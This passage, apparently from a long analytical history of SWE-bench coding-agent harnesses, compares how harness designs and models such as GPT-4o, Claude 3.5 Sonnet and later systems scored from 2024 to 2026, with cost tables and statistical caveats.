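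| | Patch correct | Patch wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 26 | 26 |
| Not accepted | 16 | 51 |

Ruan and colleagues report an accuracy of 64.7%, with 77 of the 119 decisions correct. Rejecting every patch would have given the same accuracy, because 77 of the 119 patches were wrong.

The reviewer was still useful, because half of the patches it accepted were correct, compared with 24% of those it did not accept. A maintainer who looked only at the accepted patches would waste less time but miss 16 of the 42 correct ones. The paper compares the 50% with Agentless's resolve rate of 27% to show how much better SpecRover's suggestions are. That comparison is too favourable, because 35% of all SpecRover's patches for these 119 issues were correct, whether or not the reviewer accepted them.

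### A second version of AutoCodeRover, with GPT-4o

SpecRover resolved 93 Lite issues (31.00%) at $0.65 each, and 443 issues on the full set (19.31%). Ruan and colleagues describe this as an improvement of more than 50% over AutoCodeRover, which had resolved 285 on the full set. But they had also changed the model, running SpecRover mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer model from Anthropic, and switching to GPT-4o only when a request to Claude failed.

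It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the review and the function descriptions, because the paper has no ablations that isolate their effect. The change of model could account for a good part of it, since SWE-agent resolved 69 Lite issues with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 54 with GPT-4 Turbo. The paper reports that SpecRover resolved 12 Lite issues that none of the four best other open harnesses resolved, and that in six of these SpecRover had rejected its own first patch.

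AutoCodeRover-v2 is a better comparison with Agentless because it was tested with GPT-4o. It resolved 92 Lite issues (30.67%) and 192 Verified issues (38.40%), submitting a single patch for each. It cost under $0.70 per issue, according to the project's own description, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Ruan and colleagues use the names SpecRover and AutoCodeRover-v2 for the same system, but the version tested with GPT-4o may have lacked some of the parts described in their paper.

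| Harness, with GPT-4o | Lite | Verified | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless, July | 82 (27.33%) | – | $0.34 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | 92 (30.67%) | 192 (38.40%) | Under $0.70 |
| Agentless, October | 96 (32.00%) | 194 (38.80%) | $0.70 |

AutoCodeRover-v2 had already scored 30.67% when Agentless first appeared, so the more agent-like design led by ten issues in July. By October, Agentless led by four issues on Lite and two on Verified, margins far too small to show that either design is better.

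The two harnesses are also more alike than their builders' argument suggests. If the GPT-4o version worked as the SpecRover paper describes, it followed a fixed order of stages and wrote its own reproduction test, as Agentless did. Its model could choose its searches and revise a patch after criticism, while Agentless spent about as much money writing 40 patches without any criticism.

### Issues with no clue to the location

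Xia and colleagues found one kind of issue on which agents did better. They left out 51 Lite issues that they considered flawed and sorted the rest by what the text reveals about the bug's location. Some issues describe the location in ordinary words, some include the list of files and lines from a crash, and some contain only keywords that a search might find. About half of all Lite issues identify the file, but fewer than one in ten give the exact lines.

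Agentless did about as well as the leading closed agents on all three groups. The closed agents resolved more of the issues that contained no clues. Xia and colleagues saw this as an advantage of agents, which can use more complex search tools, and as a weakness to fix in future versions of Agentless.

Agentless has to choose files mainly by their names and by how closely their text resembles the issue. But an agent can run the program, see which function produces the wrong output and follow the calls from one function to the next.

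But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because several of the companies did not name their models and some of the agents may have used a stronger one than GPT-4o. MentatBot, a closed-source agent that did use GPT-4o, resolved 114 Lite issues (38.00%), 18 more than Agentless. It also generated tests, though, and because its code is closed, outsiders can't tell how much the tests contributed and how much the search did.

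SpecRover could also search freely, but it still often failed to find the right place to edit. Ruan and colleagues set aside the failures they blamed on unclear issues and examined the remaining 100. In 61 of them, SpecRover had edited the wrong place, and in the other 39 it had found the right place but written the wrong code.

### Later uses of both designs

Both designs outlasted the models they were first used with. In September 2024, OpenAI reported SWE-bench results for its o1 models, which it ran with Agentless. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, bought AutoCodeRover in 2025. NUS Computing (2026) reports that the research now underlies a commercial product, SonarQube Remediation Agent.

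*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, still used an Agentless-style pipeline in December 2025, with existing tests, reproduction tests and a majority vote. It simplified the three-step search for the faulty code so that the model could spend more of its reasoning on the repair. The fixed stages also let the researchers train the model to write patches as a separate task, without training it to plan a long series of commands.

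## Late 2024 to 2026: how far the old models got and what newer ones did

GPT-4 Turbo's best score on Lite is still the 85 issues (28.33%) that CodeR resolved in June 2024. The best open harness for GPT-4o was Agentless, with 96 issues (32.00%) in October 2024. Two closed harnesses had already done better: MentatBot with 114 issues (38.00%) and ByteDance's MarsCode Agent with 118 (39.33%). In the two years since, only one published result for GPT-4o seems to have been higher, by two issues, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Over the same period, newer models' scores on Verified rose from about 50% to 97%, often in much simpler harnesses.

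### Finding the records

Submitters to the public leaderboards don't have to describe their harness or name their model, so the leaderboards are an awkward source for these records. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) identified the models from entry names, submission files, papers and blog posts. They covered all 79 entries on Lite and 133 on Verified up to September 18, 2025. Fourteen of the Lite entries used GPT-4o alone, with a median score of 28.8% and a maximum of 39.33%.

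The maximum of 39.33% is almost certainly MarsCode Agent's, the only harness with that score in *PatchPilot*'s list of Lite results. The list doesn't name MarsCode Agent's model, so the evidence that it ran on GPT-4o is indirect. ByteDance's paper on the harness came out in September 2024, a few months after MentatBot. GPT-4o's highest score on Lite therefore rose by only four issues after the model's first summer.

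Some of Martinez and Franch's labels are probably wrong. They credit "GPT-4" with 48.67% on Lite, 61 issues more than CodeR resolved. That is the score of Gru, a closed agent that *PatchPilot* lists with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Verified. If the GPT-4 label is wrong, CodeR still holds the GPT-4 record on Lite. They also credit GPT-4o-mini, a small model, with 64.6% on Verified, perhaps because they confused it with OpenAI's later and much stronger o4-mini.

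MarsCode Agent solved 22 more issues than Agentless, a lead too large to be luck. It still leads under the stricter grading in *UTBoost*, by 38.00% to 30.33%. Its code is closed, so outsiders can't tell what produced the lead.

On Verified, the highest score for GPT-4o alone seems to be Agentless's 38.80%. That is too low for Martinez and Franch's table of the 25 best models and combinations, where the lowest score is 58.4%.

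Cosine, a start-up, got a higher score in August 2024 with its agent Genie, but that score doesn't count here because Cosine had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) instead of using a frozen model. According to *Agentic Coding Strides Forward*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Genie resolved 50.7% of Lite and 30.1% of the full set. On Lite, it resolved 34 more issues than MarsCode Agent. Genie also had its own harness, which ran tests and returned to planning when they failed, so the extra training may not explain the whole difference.

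### Tree search with GPT-4o

*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, October 2024) was the most elaborate open attempt to raise GPT-4o's score. It built on Moatless, an open harness in which the model searches, plans and edits in a set order. The modified harness let the model go from planning to any other step, run existing tests and write new ones. These changes alone raised GPT-4o's score on Lite from 24.3% to 25.7%, or about four more issues fixed.

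They then added Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to decide which moves to explore. SWE-agent follows a single line of actions to the end. SWE-Search saves the repository's state after each action, so it can return to an earlier state and try something else. The saved states form a tree, and the harness chooses where to continue by giving each action $a$ from a state $s$ the score

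$$\text{score}=V+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_s}{n_a}}-\gamma\sqrt{d}+\alpha e^{-\beta(d-1)}$$

$V$ estimates how promising the action is. The second term favours actions the harness has rarely tried, where $n_s$ is the number of visits to the state and $n_a$ is the number of times the action has been used. If the harness has visited a state ten times and $C$ is 1, the bonus is 1.52 for an action it has used once and 0.68 for one it has used five times. The last two terms depend on the depth $d$ in the tree, and they encourage a wide search near the start and discourage very long branches.

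The same model, given different instructions, produces the estimate $V$. It reads the whole record so far and writes a score and an explanation. When the harness goes back to an earlier state, it includes the explanation in the next request. Without this feedback, the model tended to repeat nearly the same action.

The paper shows this working on a sympy issue, with the open model Qwen2.5 in place of GPT-4o. Qwen edited the code, ran some tests and stopped when they passed. The evaluation gave the result a low score because the tests had missed some cases. On the second try, Qwen wrote tests for those cases. These tests failed, and Qwen resolved the issue with further edits.

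At the end, up to five finished patches go to a debate in which copies of the model write arguments for different patches and another copy picks the winner.

With the search, GPT-4o resolved 93 Lite issues (31.0%), compared with 77 for the adapted harness without it. The gain of 16 issues is probably real. The paper reports it as 17% because it divides by the new score, but the increase over the old score is 21%. The result is still three issues below Agentless, which doesn't use tree search.

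SWE-Search lost few fixes by choosing the wrong patch. GPT-4o's pass@5 was 34.0%, or 102 issues, so always choosing the right patch would have fixed nine more. Agentless had a correct patch among its 40 candidates for 126 issues and submitted one for 96. Writing many patches with little computation for each therefore found correct fixes for more bugs than a careful search did, but also left more of those fixes unused.

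A longer search might have resolved more issues, since the number resolved was still rising with the number of search steps. Antoniades and colleagues capped the search at 100 steps to keep the experiment affordable, whereas tree searches in other fields often run for thousands.

### GPT-4o in two later harnesses

PatchPilot, from early 2025, keeps the fixed stages of Agentless and adds a way to revise a patch that fails its tests. It writes four patches at a time, ranks them by test results and sends the best one back to the model with its test failures, for up to 12 patches in total. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it resolved 136 Lite issues (45.33%).

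Its developers never ran GPT-4o on all of Lite. They tested it on 100 issues that at least one leading harness had resolved, and it fixed 19, compared with 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both scores are oddly low for issues already known to be solvable, given that Sonnet scored 45% on all of Lite, so the 19% is a poor guide to how GPT-4o would have done on the full set.

A second, more useful experiment compared PatchPilot with OpenHands, another open harness. The developers randomly picked 45 of the 102 Lite issues that both harnesses had resolved, and ran each harness on them three times with GPT-4o. PatchPilot resolved 30, 32 and 35, at an average of $0.28 per issue. OpenHands resolved 15, 20 and 21, at $0.75.

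At PatchPilot's average rate, GPT-4o would fix about 73 of the 102 issues. It would then need to fix 23 of the remaining 198 to equal Agentless, or 45 to equal MarsCode Agent. It might have matched Agentless, but there is no evidence here that it would have set a new record.

*AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, April 2026) reports the one higher score, 40.0% on Lite (120 issues), with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the August 2024 snapshot. Its harness divides the work among five roles. A Planner lists the steps, a Coder writes the patch, and a Tester writes tests for the new code. A Debugger gets up to three tries at fixing whatever fails, and a Critic passes or rejects the result. The harness also stores tasks that the Critic passed and shows the Planner the ones most similar to the current task.

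Several of the paper's numbers are hard to believe. Its simplest baseline sends GPT-4o the issue text, without any code, and asks for a patch. This reportedly resolves 14.0% of Lite, while the retrieval baseline, which did include code, resolved 2.67% with GPT-4 Turbo. A model that isn't given the code should do worse, unless it has memorised the code or the grading was lenient.

The paper also gives AgentForge a "patch rate" of 37.5%, below its resolve rate of 40.0%, which is impossible if the patch rate is the share of issues with a usable patch. Nor can 37.5% be a share of 300 issues, since that would be 112.5 issues. The five roles use under 19,000 tokens per issue, half of what AutoCodeRover needed. Kumar and colleagues also list NumPy among the benchmark's projects, but it isn't one of them. Until somebody repeats the experiment, the 40.0% is weak evidence that GPT-4o could do better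 than it did in 2024.

| Harness | Date | Model (snapshot, where known) | Lite | Attempts per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeR | June 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 85 (28.33%) | One |
| MentatBot | Summer 2024 | GPT-4o | 114 (38.00%) | – |
| MarsCode Agent | September 2024 | GPT-4o | 118 (39.33%) | – |
| Agentless | October 2024 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 96 (32.00%) | 40 patches, one submitted |
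| SWE-Search | October 2024 | GPT-4o | 93 (31.0%) | Up to five finished patches, one submitted |
| AgentForge | April 2026 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 120 (40.0%) | One, with up to three repairs |

### The same harnesses with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and a better version under the same name in October. Several builders ran it in harnesses they had already tested with GPT-4o. The Lite scores below and the Verified scores of Agentless and AutoCodeRover with Sonnet come from *PatchPilot*'s list.

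| Harness | Test set | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Lite | 18.33% | 23.00% |
| Moatless | Lite | 24.67% | 38.33% |
| Agentless | Lite | 32.00% | 40.67% |
| SWE-agent | Verified | 23.2% | 33.6% |
| Agentless | Verified | 38.80% | 50.80% |
| AutoCodeRover | Verified | 38.40% | 51.80% |

On Verified, the new model scored 10 to 13 points higher in all three harnesses. Some of that gain may come from the harnesses themselves, because their builders kept improving them under the same names. SWE-agent's two scores are probably the most comparable, since its builders ran both models within about two months of each other.

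The harness still mattered as much as the model. GPT-4o in Agentless scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-agent, on both test sets.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that the new Sonnet scored 49.0% on Verified in a harness with only two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views files and edits them by replacing a quoted piece of text. The model decides what to do and when to stop. This harness is simpler than SWE-agent, which had scored 33.6% with the June version of Sonnet, and it came within two points of Agentless, which generates dozens of patches and tests.

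A run by researchers at Princeton suggests that Anthropic's harness still contributed a lot. Their SWE-bench results page gives 38.0% for the same October snapshot, 11 points lower than with Anthropic's harness. It also gives 29.8% for the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o and 27.2% for OpenAI's o1-mini, with one run each. The entries list the models but not the harness, so the 29.8% can't be attributed to a particular design. It falls between GPT-4o's scores in SWE-agent and Agentless, as one would expect from a reasonable, fairly simple harness. The GPT-4o run cost $79.84, or 16 cents per issue.

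### mini-SWE-agent: a shell and about 100 lines

In July 2025, the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of Python. It runs the same kind of loop as SWE-agent but has no file viewer, `edit` command or syntax check, so the model has to read and change files with ordinary Linux commands.

The design of mini-SWE-agent is close to that of the shell-only agent that Yang and colleagues tested in 2024 as a comparison for SWE-agent. With GPT-4 Turbo, the shell-only agent resolved 11.00% of Lite. According to the SWE-bench website's news list, mini-SWE-agent scored 65% on Verified with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released that spring. Verified is easier than Lite, but SWE-agent's scores with GPT-4o on the two differ by only five points, so most of the increase must come from the model.

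mini-SWE-agent is the bare harness in which the benchmark's makers compare models. On the page for their SWE-bench Bash Only leaderboard, they say they don't tune it to reach higher scores and change it only for general fixes or clearer instructions.

GPT-4o reportedly scored about 21.6% on this leaderboard, close to the 23.2% it had scored in SWE-agent. If so, SWE-agent's commands helped GPT-4o little, although they had raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on Lite by seven points. GPT-4o may have been better at using the shell than GPT-4 Turbo, or mini-SWE-agent may be a better shell-only harness than the one from 2024.

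Later models did far better in the same loop. Lieret and Jimenez (2026), in *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, give 74% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Vals AI, a company that tests models, used the loop for its own SWE-bench page, where Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% by September 1, 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because it no longer separates them. (Some of these scores may owe something to answers in the training data.)

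Small differences between such scores mean little, even when the harness has the same name. SWE-bench (2025) reported about 65% for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but Vals AI reported 69.0% for GPT-5. For Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-bench reported 74% and Vals AI reported 76.4%.

### How much the harness still matters

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, concluded that a score on Verified depends as much on the harness as on the model. They gave three examples. GPT-4o went from 23% in SWE-agent to 33.2% in Agentless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless.

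R1 is the most striking example, and its trouble with tool calls explains why. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools, which ended the run. Agentless doesn't require tool calls, so a model that reasons well but handles tools badly loses much less.

Epoch AI rebuilt its harness in February 2026 and retested its main models. It reports on its SWE-bench page that the scores improved significantly. The new harness gives the model a shell, a file editor in Anthropic's style and a patch tool in OpenAI's style. At the same time, Epoch AI changed the software environments and raised the token limits, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the tools.

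In Vals AI's results, however, two models of 2026 scored higher in mini-SWE-agent, a plain loop, than in the coding programs their own developers sell. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% in a harness from the company Factory. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

But Codex and Claude Code were faster and cheaper. GPT-5.5 took about seven minutes and cost $1.36 per issue in mini-SWE-agent, compared with under two minutes and $0.65 in Codex. Opus 4.8 took over nine minutes in mini-SWE-agent and just over two in Claude Code. The models may have scored higher in mini-SWE-agent because they worked for longer, and a company selling a product has reasons to prefer a quick answer.

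The table lists these pairs with others on Verified. The last column shows the share of failures in the lower-scoring harness that disappears in the higher-scoring one.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points | Fewer failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October | 38.0% (Princeton's run) | 49.0% (Anthropic) | 11.0 | 18% |
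| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless) | 24.6 | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% (standard) | 70.2% (custom) | 7.9 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% (mini-SWE-agent) | 76.8% (EPAM) | 11.8 | 34% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% (Codex) | 82.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 6.2 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.8% (Claude Code) | 88.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 2.8 | 20% |

EPAM is a software company whose closed-source agent led Verified in August 2025, according to Martinez and Franch. The other figures come from the runs described above.

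The gain from a better harness, measured in percentage points, seems to shrink as models improve, partly because a model that already resolves 86% of the issues can't gain 15 points. The share of failures removed shows no clear decline, and was between a fifth and a third for most of these models, old and new. These comparisons aren't a fair sample, though, because people tend to publish striking differences, and the gap for Opus 4.8 could be partly luck.

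The higher-scoring harness did change, from a pipeline with 40 patches and generated tests for GPT-4o to the plain loop for the models of 2026.

### Had builders run out of ideas?

Harness builders may have stopped raising GPT-4o's scores because they had nothing left to try. The similar scores of the open harnesses suggest this. By late 2024, a tree search, a fixed pipeline and a harness built on code structure had each resolved between 92 and 96 Lite issues with GPT-4o. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) reviewed 80 approaches and found that no single architecture was consistently ahead.

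Some additions brought no clear gain. RepoGraph gave Agentless a map of how the code fits together. With GPT-4o, this version resolved 89 issues, seven more than Agentless had in July 2024, but the difference is small enough that it could be luck. In tests of PatchPilot, having the model write several versions of each step in its repair plan cost much more and didn't raise the score, because the versions were too similar.

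Yet MentatBot and MarsCode Agent had resolved about 20 more issues with GPT-4o than any of these open systems, so the open harnesses had not reached the model's limit. GPT-4o also seems to have been capable of fixing even more bugs. In SWE-Search, four mostly weaker models resolved 33 issues that GPT-4o missed. Luck explains some of these, but they can't all have been too hard for a model as capable as GPT-4o.

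New harness ideas also kept raising scores with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PatchPilot's developers started with a simple version that used a majority vote, then added one part at a time, testing on all 300 Lite issues.

| Version of PatchPilot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Simple search and patch writing, majority vote | 98 |
| Search tools, a review of the location, and a plan before each patch | 116 |
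| Reproduction test added | 111 |
| Existing tests added | 125 |
| Failed patches returned to the model for revision | 136 |

The drop from 116 to 111 could be chance, but the total rise of 38 issues is too large to be. Agentless had gained 19 with GPT-4o by adding both kinds of tests to its majority vote.

PatchPilot also has a trick that none of the 2024 harnesses in this history used. If it has a working reproduction test, it runs the test on older versions of the project until it finds the change that introduced the bug, and shows that change to the model. It found one for only 18 Lite issues but resolved 13 of them. (These may have been easy bugs anyway, since each had a test that worked.)

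On Verified, the best entry using only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 62.8%, almost 30 points above SWE-agent's score with the June version of the model. Builders clearly still had ideas for improving harnesses at the end of 2024. The same ideas may not have helped GPT-4o as much, because revising a failed patch requires a model that can use information from the failure.

### The move to better models

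The timing fits a simpler explanation, that builders stopped using the old models. CodeR set its record with GPT-4 Turbo the month after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the later harnesses that set records ran GPT-4o instead. Builders then moved on from GPT-4o too. They submitted 17 Lite entries using only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than for any other single model in Martinez and Franch's table. Verified had far fewer entries than Lite in mid-September 2024, but by mid-November each had 41. The last Lite entry Martinez and Franch found is from June 27, 2025.

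Augment Code said in *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* that it chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Anthropic's models were then the best at code. It copied the design of its harness from Anthropic's account of the 49.0% result and used o1 to choose among the answers. The combination scored 65.4%.

Switching models was better value than improving a harness. Moatless resolved 41 more Lite issues with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with GPT-4o, for an extra 17 cents per issue. SWE-agent resolved 14 more with the same switch, and its cost per issue fell from $2.53 to $1.62. Adding reproduction tests to Agentless took months of work and resolved 15 more issues, for about the same extra cost as Moatless's switch.

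The few later attempts with GPT-4o include PatchPilot's two partial tests, Princeton's rerun, the reported run in mini-SWE-agent, and AgentForge. The best-supported of the three explanations is that the record stopped rising mostly because people had little interest in testing the model. The leaderboards can't show how high GPT-4o could have scored in harnesses where nobody ran it.

### What training took over

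A third possibility is that newer models learned during training to do what the harnesses of 2024 had done for older models. That could explain why so few people went back to the older models, but it can't directly explain GPT-4o's plateau, since training a new model doesn't change an old one.

SWE-agent is the most direct test of whether a special interface still helps newer models. In 2024, its commands raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on Lite from 11.00% with a plain shell to 18.00%, a gain of seven points. In 2025, Martinez and Franch put SWE-agent at about 66% on Verified, apparently with Claude Sonnet 4. The same model scored 65% in mini-SWE-agent, which has only a plain shell, a difference of about one point.

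Some builders found that extra tools didn't help. bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* describes an agent that also ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Its developers got their best results when they removed their custom tools and kept two, including the shell, that Anthropic had trained the model to use. Epoch AI similarly chose its tools because they match those the two leading developers offer with their models.

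*PatchPilot* contains a small example of the same change. Adding a summary of each suspicious function to the request for a patch improved the results with GPT-4o but not with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o3-mini, presumably because those models could work out what a function did by reading it.

Training hasn't replaced everything that harnesses do. R1 needed a pipeline that didn't rely on tools, and EPAM's agent scored almost 12 points more than mini-SWE-agent when both used Claude Sonnet 4. A harness can also combine different models, which training a single model can't do. Lieret and Jimenez point to a result in which randomly switching between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 during a run raised the score, and Aider had earlier solved a few more issues by alternating between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

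Gains from learning to use a shell are also hard to separate from gains in general programming skill. A model that writes the right fix on its first attempt needs less revision, voting or testing, whatever it has learned about tools. The comparison between SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent shows that the special interface lost its value, but not how much of the rise from 11% to 97% came from skills that a harness had once supplied.

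### Running the old snapshots again

The obvious experiment would be to run GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in the harnesses of 2025 and 2026, but ordinary API access to GPT-4 Turbo ended in March 2026, and OpenAI had scheduled access to the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which Agentless used, to end that October. AgentForge's results suggest that the August 2024 snapshot was still in use not long before April 2026, but a rerun with that later snapshot would leave some doubt about whether the harness or the model had changed the score.

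Cost was probably not the obstacle while the models were available. PatchPilot cost $0.28 per issue with GPT-4o, and at that rate a run on all 300 Lite issues would have cost about $84, or somewhat more if the harder issues needed extra attempts.

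## How large the gains were and which harness changes produced them

There are no recent runs of the old snapshots, so the gain has to be measured from scores published at the time. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo resolved 8 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite with the retrieval baseline and 85 with CodeR. With the same model, CodeR therefore resolved 77 more issues, or 10.6 times as many. The multiple is much less certain than the difference because it is calculated by dividing by a count of only eight.

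### Scores on each test set

In the tables below, each multiple compares a score with the lowest one listed for the same snapshot on the same issues. Most of the Lite results are these:

| Model (snapshot) | Harness | Attempts per issue | Cost per issue | Resolved | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Retrieval baseline | One | $0.13 | 8 (2.67%) | 1 |
| | Shell only | One | $1.46 | 33 (11.00%) | 4.1 |
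| | SWE-agent | One | $2.51 | 54 (18.00%) | 6.8 |
| | CodeR | One | $3.09 | 85 (28.33%) | 10.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | AutoCodeRover | One | $0.43 | 57 (19.00%) | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Retrieval baseline | One | $0.25 | 13 (4.33%) | 1 |
| | SWE-agent | One | $3.41 | 35 (11.67%) | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | SWE-agent | One | $2.53 | 55 (18.33%) | 1 |
| | Agentless, October | 40 patches, one submitted | $0.70 | 96 (32.00%) | 1.7 |

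The shell-only cost is an average over resolved issues only, so the average over all issues is probably higher. For Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent, the table uses the 35 issues that Chen and colleagues took from the public leaderboard. With the 13.00% that Yang and colleagues report, the multiple would be 3.0.

On the full set of 2,294 issues, the costs for SWE-agent again cover only resolved issues:

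| Model (snapshot) | Harness | Attempts per issue | Cost per issue | Resolved | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Retrieval baseline | One | $0.13 | 1.31% | 1 |
| | SWE-agent | One | $1.59 | 12.47% | 9.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | AutoCodeRover | One | – | 12.42% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Retrieval baseline | One | $0.25 | 3.79% | 1 |
| | SWE-agent | One | $2.59 | 10.46% | 2.8 |

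For Verified, the sources give scores but no costs:

| Model (snapshot) | Harness | Attempts per issue | Resolved | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Retrieval baseline | One | 2.8% | 1 |
| | SWE-agent | One | 22.4% | 8.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Retrieval baseline | One | 7.0% | 1 |
| | SWE-agent | One | 18.2% | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | SWE-agent | One | 23.2% | 1 |
| | Agentless, October | 40 patches, one submitted | 38.8% | 1.7 |

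Martinez and Franch found two Verified entries that used GPT-4, with a median score of 12.6% and a maximum of 22.4%. The median of two scores is their average, so the lower entry must have scored 2.8%. It is presumably the retrieval baseline.

SWE-agent multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's baseline score by seven to ten on all three sets, and Claude 3 Opus's by slightly under three. The sets overlap, so these aren't three independent tests, but the results suggest that the multiple depended more on the model than on the choice of issues.

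The gain came from more than one project. On Lite, GPT-4 Turbo went from 5 to 30 resolved issues in Django and from 3 to 24 in the other eleven projects combined.

### Multiples of a very small number

Eight successes in 300 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.4% to 5.2% (a 95% interval), and that uncertainty carries over to any multiple of the baseline. If two harnesses resolve $a$ and $b$ issues out of $n$, an approximate interval for the ratio $b/a$ comes from dividing it and multiplying it by

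$$\exp\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}-\frac{2}{n}}\right)$$

For 8 and 85 issues out of 300, this factor is 2.03, so "10.6 times" could be anywhere from about 5 to 21 times. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the smaller count, because 1/8 is more than ten times as large as 1/85.

The formula assumes that the two runs used different issues. They used the same ones, but accounting for that would narrow the interval only slightly, to 5.5–20.5 even if CodeR fixed all eight issues that the baseline fixed.

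If the baseline had happened to fix four more issues, the multiple would have fallen to 7, and with four fewer it would have risen to 21. The number of additional issues fixed would have stayed between 73 and 81.

The next table splits the rise into steps, all measured with the same model snapshot on Lite. It includes odds ratios, based on the number of issues resolved versus the number left unresolved (8 to 292 for the baseline, 85 to 215 for CodeR).

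| Step | More issues | Points | Multiple, with 95% interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline to shell only | 25 | 8.3 | 4.1 (1.9 to 8.8) | 4.5 |
| Shell only to SWE-agent | 21 | 7.0 | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.4) | 1.8 |
| SWE-agent to CodeR | 31 | 10.3 | 1.6 (1.2 to 2.1) | 1.8 |
| Whole rise | 77 | 25.7 | 10.6 (5.2 to 21.5) | 14.4 |

The first step multiplied the score by far the most, but the last step added the most solved issues. The number of additional issues solved matters more to a maintainer with many open bugs, while the multiple better shows how badly an early test underestimated the model.

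Odds ratios help compare gains that start from different scores, because a harness that already resolves 60% of issues can't double its score. With GPT-4o, switching from SWE-agent to Agentless added 13.7 points on Lite and 15.6 on Verified, but the odds ratio was 2.1 on both, so the improvement was probably about equally large on the two sets.

GPT-4 Turbo's multiple of 10.6 is much larger than GPT-4o's 1.7 only because it is measured from a retrieval baseline. GPT-4o's is measured from SWE-agent, since no retrieval-baseline score was available. Compared with SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo's best score was 1.6 times as high, in CodeR, while GPT-4o's score was 1.7 times as high in Agentless and 2.1 times as high in the closed harness MentatBot.

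Many of the smaller gaps in these tables could easily be due to chance. For example, AutoCodeRover and SWE-agent differed on 49 issues, with one system resolving 26 that the other missed and the other resolving 23. If each system were equally likely to be the one to resolve each of those issues, a gap at least that large would appear more than three times in four.

### How much the model contributed

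GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o fixed almost the same number of issues in SWE-agent, with 54 and 55 on Lite and 112 and 116 on Verified. The switch to GPT-4o in mid-2024 therefore seems to explain little of the overall rise. Two runs on Lite can differ by about a dozen issues through luck alone, so GPT-4o's true advantage could be that much larger, but this is still far less than the 88-issue rise on Lite from GPT-4 Turbo in the retrieval baseline to GPT-4o in Agentless.

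SWE-agent may not be a fair test of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, since its commands were developed for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o used about 498,000 tokens per issue, compared with 245,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, but the cost per issue was the same because GPT-4o's tokens were about half the price.

Xia and colleagues list enough Lite results to compare several models in the two oldest harnesses:

| Model | Retrieval baseline | SWE-agent |
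|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | – |
| Claude 2 | 9 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 | 54 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 13 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | – | 55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 69 |

The gap between the best and worst of four models was only 12 issues with the retrieval baseline but 34 with SWE-agent. A weak harness can hide differences between models as well as lower all their scores.

The gain from a harness also depends on the model. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 46 more issues with SWE-agent than with the baseline, while Claude 3 Opus fixed 22 more. Any estimate of the percentage of progress that came from harnesses therefore depends on which model it starts from.

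### Reaching the right code

A harness can raise the score by helping the model find the faulty code or by helping it write a correct fix. Xia and colleagues checked whether each patch changed all the files, functions and lines that the developer changed, which roughly separates the two effects.

| Harness | Model | Right file | Right functions | Right lines | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
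| Retrieval baseline | GPT-4 Turbo | 47.3% | 23.3% | 12.7% | 2.67% |
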